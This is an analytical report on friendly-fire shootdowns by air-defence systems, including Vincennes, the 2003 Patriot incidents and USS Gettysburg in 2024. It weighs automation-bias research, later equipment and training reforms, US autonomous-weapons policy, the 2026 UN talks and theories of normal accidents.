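| Soviet alarm, 1983 | About five minutes | Operators watching the satellite picture | No weapon to stop; Petrov could only advise | Knew of earlier false alarms |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes, during a gun battle | Correct height and civil code, on the ship's own displays | Yes | Almost none with airliners |
| Tornado, 2003 | Ten seconds to a minute | Almost none | Yes | Drills without false alarms |
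| F/A-18, 2003 | Less than ten seconds after launch, by one account | A second battery's report, perhaps with the same error | Yes, by aborting the missiles | Drills without false alarms |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | 45 seconds | Little, once the call to the coordination centre failed | Yes, and orders not to fire | Not published |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | 92 seconds between the two shots | Friendly tracks on another display in the strike group | Yes, for the captain and the admiral's staff | Little as a group |

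In all five cases that involved a weapon, someone had the authority to hold fire. Authority is the easiest of the four to provide, since it takes only a rule and a switch. Most of the crews, however, lacked a second source of information, or practice in using one.

The table cannot show how often supervisors succeed, because dismissing a false track seldom leads to an inquiry. Patriot crews in 2003 evidently ignored some of the false missiles on their screens. Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, though under much milder conditions.

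### What people do when an aid is wrong

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges. A hundred times during the session, an event on the map or gauges required the student to press a button.

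Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 per cent, compared with 0.18, or 3 per cent, for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. Psychologists call missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error.

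Students who used the aid still did better than those who worked alone, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7. But the aid by itself was correct on 88 events, so the students supervising it added almost nothing. They corrected between five and six of its twelve failures but got about five events wrong that it had handled correctly.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second person made no measurable difference, even though both members of the pair were responsible for watching the screen. Displaying "verify" with every instruction did not help, nor did telling students they had to check. The only training that worked taught students about the two typical errors and how to avoid them. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary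 training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everybody else.

The result for pairs is discouraging for control rooms, which rely on several people watching the same air picture. It may not fully apply to them, because the second student also had to solve multiplication problems. But control room officers have other work too, as did the officer who advised the captain of Vincennes.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits made these errors too, not just students with little at stake on a simulator. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible. Some pilots later falsely remembered seeing signs they had expected, which makes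 the Vincennes crew's memories of a descending aircraft seem less strange.

### Friend or enemy, with advice from an AI

A more recent experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), used a task closer to air defence. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then got advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

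People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often when the adviser was supposed to be well tested.

These figures measure reliance, which is a bias only if people rely on the advice more than they should. The respondents got an average of 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do the task lose little by following even doubtful advice, but a trained operator would lose more.

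Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior soldiers would do such a task and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gives reason to expect a difference. It repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university.

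The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52 per cent. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the estimated chance of following wrong AI advice was 8 per cent for a cadet and 18 per cent for a civilian. The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the civilians were almost equally likely to change theirs for either.

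Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and they answered three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets also knew more about AI, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for knowledge of AI, practice scores, age and sex.

The study's other main result is doubtful. Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. But this figure seems to include trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The researchers meant to exclude those trials. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, of which four in nine, or about 524, should have come with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it can hardly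 have excluded the trials where the person and the AI agreed.

Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of wrong instructions and the cadets only about 8 per cent, partly because the students were busy with the joystick. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they heard the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the system's label first. This order may matter a great deal. If it does, operators might catch more errors by judging a track's speed and height before the label appears, although this would take seconds they may not have.

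Both survey experiments probably understate how readily a real crew defers to its system, because participants had not sat through hours of quiet and had no reason to fear being hit. The design also could not detect omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Even the cadets were future officers taking an introductory international relations course, not missile operators.

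### The Navy's experiments after Vincennes

After the attacks on USS Stark and Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains why even skilled people find it hard to decide whether an aircraft is a threat. A crew with complete data would weigh about twelve variables for each aircraft, and two or three are seldom enough to decide. For example, crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. The crew also has to remember how each value has changed, for several aircraft at once.

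Experienced officers rarely compare all the options in such conditions. They recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before, and that suggests a response. This is fast and usually works, but it depends on having met the right situations. An officer who has practised only against attackers may too easily mistake something else for one.

The programme first ran experienced teams through deliberately difficult simulations, using the Navy's existing equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the teams confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever they learned later. These errors closely resemble those on Vincennes, which suggests that its crew were not unusually careless.

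The researchers then built a display that reduced how much officers had to remember. It plotted each aircraft's past height and distance on a graph, so that an officer could see a climb without comparing numbers. Another panel listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as a threat, along with the assumptions behind each view. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, contrast this with a display that only tells the user what to do. A person told only to fire has to work backwards to the reasons. Officers who tried early versions said they wanted to see the raw data before deciding to shoot.

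Eight expert teams each ran two simulated missions with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the important aircraft in the early and middle parts of a mission, and more often took defensive action in time. They also spent less time asking each other for basic data. Late in the mission, when the dangerous aircraft may have been obvious anyway, they did equally well without it.

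This is better evidence about real crews than any survey of the public, but Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams fired at friendly or neutral aircraft. Officers rated the panel of evidence highly as a protection against such mistakes, but that is only their opinion. Taking defensive action sooner helps against a real attacker but could endanger an airliner, so the experiment does not show whether the display would have saved Flight 655.

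The programme also developed training. In 1999, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described a course that took about five and a half hours. Teams practised on simulated missions, then replayed them, pausing at the difficult moments to discuss what they should have done. One typical problem was an aircraft that could already fire at the ship while still in its own country's airspace, where the rules did not yet allow the crew to warn it.

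### Why monitoring is a different job

Hawley argues that supervising a nearly autonomous system is a different job from operating one by hand, and in some ways a harder one. An operator who tracks and engages targets by hand builds up a picture of the sky in the process. A supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and people are very bad at watching closely for hours when nothing happens.

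According to Hawley, a long run without errors makes operators complacent, and they stop making checks. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software could therefore make its supervisors worse at catching the errors that remain.

When something goes wrong, the supervisor has to work out what is happening before they can intervene. Operators who have been out of the loop notice a problem later and take longer to respond. They may also have lost the skills they need, because the machine has been doing the work. Hawley concludes that automation often increases the need for training, although people commonly expect the opposite. A supervisor has to understand how the system reaches its conclusions to know when to overrule it.

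Hawley therefore recommends that crews start by assuming the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when they can trust it. Instructors should give them "tough cases" that stretch their judgement, and units should keep them in the job long enough to become experts. Hawley also criticises the Pentagon's weapons development process, in which officials fix detailed requirements at the start, then proceed through testing to field use without returning to earlier stages. Crews often discover an automated system's weaknesses only after they receive it.

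Hawley does not think training will solve the problem entirely. Simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which a supervisor matters most, and he admits he is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. He calls it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. He says some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, manage risky technology reliably and have staff who stay wary even when all seems well, but in his view the Army's Patriot units were not among them.

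### Is human control already a formality?

Diplomats and campaigners say people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that can select their own targets. The researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that automation in air defence has already reduced this control to a formality. Kahn and colleagues cite similar warnings that AI decision aids could turn operators into passive recipients of the software's output.

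Hawley supports part of this criticism from inside the Army. For about 20 years, American air defence systems had been required to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet the requirement. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

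Defenders of automation answer that people cannot keep up with a fast attack and are often less accurate than the machine. Hawley agrees that people cannot keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He also warns against the opposite of blind trust, where supervisors interfere so much that the system cannot respond in time. Skitka's first experiment supports the point about accuracy, since the students did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one.

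Both Patriot shootdowns support the critics. Each time, the machine was wrong and human control did not prevent the shootdown. In one case, the crew authorised a shot based on a label they could not check. In the other, an officer's order apparently caused an unintended launch.

Petrov's case shows that a supervisor can correctly doubt a machine, as do the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers checked the raw sensor data. But these people supervised warning systems, which left minutes for discussion and could not fire anything. Their success is a reason to design systems that give supervisors time and a second source of data. It is little evidence of whether a missile crew would do as well in 30 seconds.

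The Vincennes case seems to favour the defenders, because the data were right and the crew misread them. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so Kahn and colleagues are wrong to write that it correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. An automatic system might have fired too, since the Navy labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Showing the aircraft's climb clearly on the large screens, as Crowe proposed, would have been a much smaller change than letting the computer decide.

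The Gettysburg incident does not fully support either side, because both the equipment and the crew failed. Human control still made a difference that night, because a shout stopped the attack on the third jet, but it came too late for the first.

The critics are largely right that people have little control in the last seconds before a shot, when the crew has a single label for the target and no time to question it. People have more control earlier, when they choose when to switch on automatic fire, which kinds of target it covers and where friendly aircraft may fly. When dozens of missiles attack at once, these earlier choices are almost the only control people can have.

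Rules that only tell operators to be careful will probably achieve little. According to Kahn and colleagues, a draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. The students Skitka tested were told to verify, but the instructions mostly did not help them. A commander who expects only a few missiles can do more by requiring confirmation from a second source before each shot, but against a short-range ballistic missile that confirmation has to arrive within seconds.

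## What changes did the investigators ask for, and were they made?

After most of the American shootdowns, investigators asked for better displays, more reliable identification and harder training. The armed forces agreed to much of this and carried out some of it. There is far less public evidence that the changes worked, and some of the old faults came back in newer equipment.

| Request | What followed | What tests or combat showed |
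|---|---|---|
| Altitude on the large Aegis screens (1988) | The Navy researched new displays; it is unclear how much reached the fleet | A prototype helped officers in simulations |
| Better Patriot software and more operator control (2004–2005) | New software; the Army stopped using automatic mode | Crews still "shot down" friendly aircraft in a 2006 test |
| Reliable IFF (2005) | Mode 5 replaced Mode 4, with a deadline of 2020 | Mode 5 replies did not appear on USS Gettysburg's displays in 2024 |
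| A shared air picture (2005) | The Pentagon approved full production of a new command network in 2023 | Successful intercepts, but little public data on friendly aircraft |
| Aegis repairs and joint training (2025) | The Navy has spent more than $55 million on Aegis faults | No published test |

### Aegis after 1988

Three of Rear Admiral Fogarty's recommendations in the U.S. Department of Defense report on Flight 655 concerned equipment. He asked the Navy to find out why the control room's voice circuit got worse under heavy use, to reconsider whether the large screens should show altitude, and to look for a way to make the IFF range gate follow a selected aircraft. On USS Vincennes the gate had stayed near the airfield while the airliner flew on, which probably produced the false military code.

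Defense Secretary Carlucci approved the report on 19 August 1988. He announced that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But Fogarty's wording required the Navy only to study the displays, so it could have complied without changing them.

Admiral Crowe also wanted a senior officer in the control room to confirm any important report that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just as the captain was about to fire. On Vincennes, that would have meant glancing at a readout to see whether the aircraft was really descending.

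Fogarty also suggested making live missile exercises more realistic by having some of the approaching drones fly like airliners and transmit suitable transponder codes, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as shooting.

The Navy's main response was the research programme on decision making under stress. In 1999, eleven years after the shootdown, Johnston and colleagues were still planning experiments that would combine the programme's prototype display with the new training.

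Whatever the Navy did about the range gate, it still had a related IFF problem in 2024, when Gettysburg's crew could not rely on their system to match IFF replies with tracks.

### Patriot's new software

After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley and his team made two main recommendations to the Army: soldiers should make the final decision to fire instead of simply accepting the system's advice, and crews should have much more expertise. The Defense Science Board also wanted training to include confusing situations and surprises.

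The Army told MIT Technology Review that it was changing hardware, software and tactics, but gave no details (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). Postol had said that two of the interceptors changed course sharply to reach the friendly jets, which suggested a fault in their homing as well as in the classification software. It is not publicly known whether the Army found or corrected such a fault.

Post-Deployment Build 6 was a software package meant to correct many of the weaknesses that had appeared in Iraq. The Army tested it in 2006 together with a new Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at the battalion command post modelled on a warship's control room. If the idea worked, this team would take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's van.

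Hawley's team observed the test and the months of training before it. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required level of performance. During the test, friendly-fire incidents were "still all-too-frequent", as were dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Army evaluators concluded that Build 6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

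The poor preparation also made the results hard to interpret. An error could come from the software, the crew or both, and the organisers rewrote parts of the test to suit crews who were not ready. Hawley calls this a "hollow test", one that meets the requirement to hold a test but teaches little about the system.

Even so, the formal request to release Build 6 to units mostly ignored the training problems. Hawley writes that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release on the promise of later repairs. Army rules contributed to this. They required the programme manager to produce a plan for correcting any hardware fault found in testing, and evaluators monitored progress. Evaluators could report poor training found in testing to the commands responsible, but could not make them respond.

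Hawley was defending his own recommendations, so he was not neutral. But the Pentagon's test office later reported much the same problem. In tests of two later versions, Builds 6.5 and 7, it found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

The test office had also seen a gap in the tests. Its 2005 chapter *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program* covers five flight tests, and Patriot hit its targets in three of them. All the targets imitated ballistic missiles, so the tests could not show whether the system would recognise a friendly jet. The test office recommended more simulators that could present crews with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, and tests during large exercises with many types of aircraft.

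The clearest change is that the Army no longer uses automatic mode, which removes the hazard that caught the tactical director by surprise in 2003. This change might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down chose to fire.

The British inquiry's findings pointed to a cockpit warning when the IFF set failed and ground checks that covered every mode as two simple remedies for the Tornado itself. It is hard to tell from public documents how fully the Royal Air Force adopted them before retiring the aircraft in 2019.

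### Reliable IFF and a shared air picture

In 2005 the Defense Science Board wanted two improvements that the Army could not make alone: identification friend or foe (IFF) systems that worked, and a way for Patriot batteries, ships and radar aircraft to share information.

The Pentagon responded to the first with Mode 5, which became compulsory 17 years after the Tornado shootdown. But a reply helps only if it reaches the person deciding whether to fire, and both the 2013 trial and the Gettysburg shootdown exposed problems with passing on or displaying replies.

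For the second, the Army first planned to turn Patriot into the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a joint project with Germany and Italy. MEADS would have had a network linking its parts and radars that covered every direction, whereas a Patriot radar covers only one sector. In 2011 the Pentagon decided to finish developing MEADS but not to buy it, and the Army kept Patriot.

The network continued in a separate project, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which Northrop Grumman began developing in 2010. IBCS replaces Patriot's own control stations and combines measurements from several radars into one track. A launcher can then fire at a target that its own battery's radar cannot detect.

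This could prevent some of the errors of 2003. A computer comparing positions from several radars might have exposed a "ghost" missile of the kind Postol suspects near Karbala. A battery cut off from its headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado, could also receive identifications from other units. But a wrong label would spread just as quickly, and units that saw the same label might mistake it for independent confirmation.

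An early version of the network did badly in a test with soldiers in 2016 because the software was immature. In 2020 soldiers used an improved version to shoot down targets imitating cruise and ballistic missiles, and after a longer operational test in 2022 the Pentagon approved full production in April 2023. The best-publicised results were intercepts, which show that the network can guide a missile to a target but not how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a target over a whole war.

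### Repairs after the Gettysburg shootdown

U.S. Fleet Forces Command published a summary of the Gettysburg report in December 2025. In it, the command blamed training and teamwork and left out the faulty IFF system, although other Navy officials acknowledged the software problem.

Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, promised changes to prevent similar incidents, but the summary does not list any. A useful test would be to have a cruiser track returning jets while some of their IFF replies and data-link reports fail, then count how many jets the crew wrongly labels as missiles. No such result is public, so it is impossible to tell how much the repairs have reduced the risk.

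### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first set out its general policy on autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The latest version known to be in force is from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which also notes that international talks have not produced an agreed definition of such weapons.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this by deciding where, when and against what a weapon may operate, so a person does not have to approve every shot. The military must also test weapons realistically, limit the area in which they operate and make it possible to stop them.

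Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. But the directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review if an operator supervises them and can intervene. The exemption covers weapons that protect a crewed base, ship or vehicle from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, as Phalanx does. These weapons may not select people as targets. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend some uncrewed vehicles.

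The exemption makes sense because a ship under missile attack has no time for a committee review. But it relies heavily on the supervisor, who has been a weak point in practice. These weapons must still pass the ordinary tests, so it matters a good deal whether those tests include friendly aircraft and tired crews with average training.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards and reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an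 Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people often confuse operator-supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones.

The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Congress was considering its own rules. The Senate's draft was more specific than the House version, which left more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

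American targeting doctrine is moving towards supervisory control. A revision approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official said that people remain in the loop for critical decisions. If the doctrine becomes practice, more soldiers will have to monitor automated systems, a job that Patriot crews found very difficult.

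### The UN talks of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to develop an international instrument within two years. They did not agree to make it legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have.

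About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the convention's consensus rule, one country can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest.

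Such a treaty might restrict Patriot's automatic mode or Phalanx, depending on how it defined autonomy. It would do little about most of the shootdowns since 1988. A person decided to fire in the Vincennes, Tornado, Tehran and Gettysburg cases, so a rule that only required a human decision would not have prevented them. Rules about testing, training and the quality of the information people receive would address these cases better.

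### How reliable are the investigations?

Armed forces usually investigate their own mistakes, partly because they have the equipment, the secret data and the power to question the crew. They may also have reason to protect the commanders who ordered the investigation.

Fogarty was director of policy and plans at US Central Command. General Crist, who led that command, appointed him and then reviewed his report, so both men had to judge their own organisation's instructions and decisions. Crowe, the next reviewer, had initially told the public that the airliner was diving outside its normal corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts.

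Fogarty's report nevertheless contradicted Crowe on the main facts, because the ship's tapes were hard to dispute. Fogarty's position may have had more influence on his conclusions. He recommended no changes to the rules of engagement, but suggested that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf. This would have made airliners look less threatening by changing their behaviour rather than that of the warships.

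An outside inquiry can reach a broader conclusion, as the British board did about the Tornado. The Royal Air Force had an interest in the conclusion too, but its account is more credible because it also listed faults in its own aircraft and instructions. Independent investigators can establish less without access to evidence, as Canada's experts found when they examined Iran's account of Flight PS752.

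Secrecy also makes it hard to follow what happened to recommendations. Crist rejected three of Fogarty's, and the released copy omits the text of all three. His reasons show only that one involved a diplomatic message and another the wording of radio warnings. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew exactly how Patriot classifies tracks could disguise an attack, but it is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from learning whether crews had completed their training.

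Hindsight is another problem. Once investigators know the target was friendly, the signs that it was friendly stand out, but the crew saw those signs among many other signals. In 2003, Patriot crews who trusted the system's label shot down nine real missiles, and nobody asked whether they should have doubted it. A fair test of a decision is whether it would have seemed reasonable if the target had been hostile. The Gettysburg investigators tried to judge the captain by the information he had at the time, but knowing the outcome may still have made the right answer look more obvious.

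Blaming people can also end an inquiry too early. When Fogarty's findings leaked in 1988, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the crew had failed, not Aegis. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he also wanted the Navy to redesign its displays. Equipment can work as designed and still make a mistake likely, so a navy that only replaces the captain leaves the next one with the same problem.

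Explaining accidents by earlier decisions about design and training, as Hawley does, is more useful for preventing the next one, but it can spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to answer for it. Both kinds of blame can apply to the same accident, since a captain can make an unreasonable decision with equipment that an admiral should not have sent to sea.

### Are such accidents normal?

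The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresaw, which Perrow called interactive complexity, and the systems are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

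Perrow argues that a new safeguard makes a system more complex and can create a new way to fail. The loss of the F/A-18 fits this argument closely, because the order to keep Patriot's launchers on standby was a precaution.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. The crews were young and turnover was high, but they trained constantly, checked each other's work, and let even junior sailors stop a landing if they saw a hazard. The researchers called such organisations "high-reliability organisations".

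Gettysburg was protecting an aircraft carrier, so it should have been close to this ideal. But it had rarely sailed with the strike group, and nobody challenged the captain in time. The high-reliability researchers could reasonably say that the Navy had neglected the practices that make carriers safe. Perrow could answer that long deployments, budget cuts and runs of good luck eventually lead every large organisation to neglect them.

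The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the optimists, but he found more near-disasters than their theory would predict, and organisations that often hid their errors instead of learning from them. No accidental nuclear war occurred, which supporters of either theory can cite as evidence.

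This is a weakness in both theories. A critic can say that Perrow calls a system too complex only once it has failed, and that the Berkeley group calls an organisation highly reliable only until it has an accident. The theories are more useful as guides to what to change. Perrow's favours loosening the system, for instance by making crews wait for a second source before they fire at a possible aircraft. The Berkeley research favours more practice and more freedom to object. A navy can do both when its own jets are returning. A crew facing a ballistic missile has hardly any time for delay, so it has to settle most disagreements in training.
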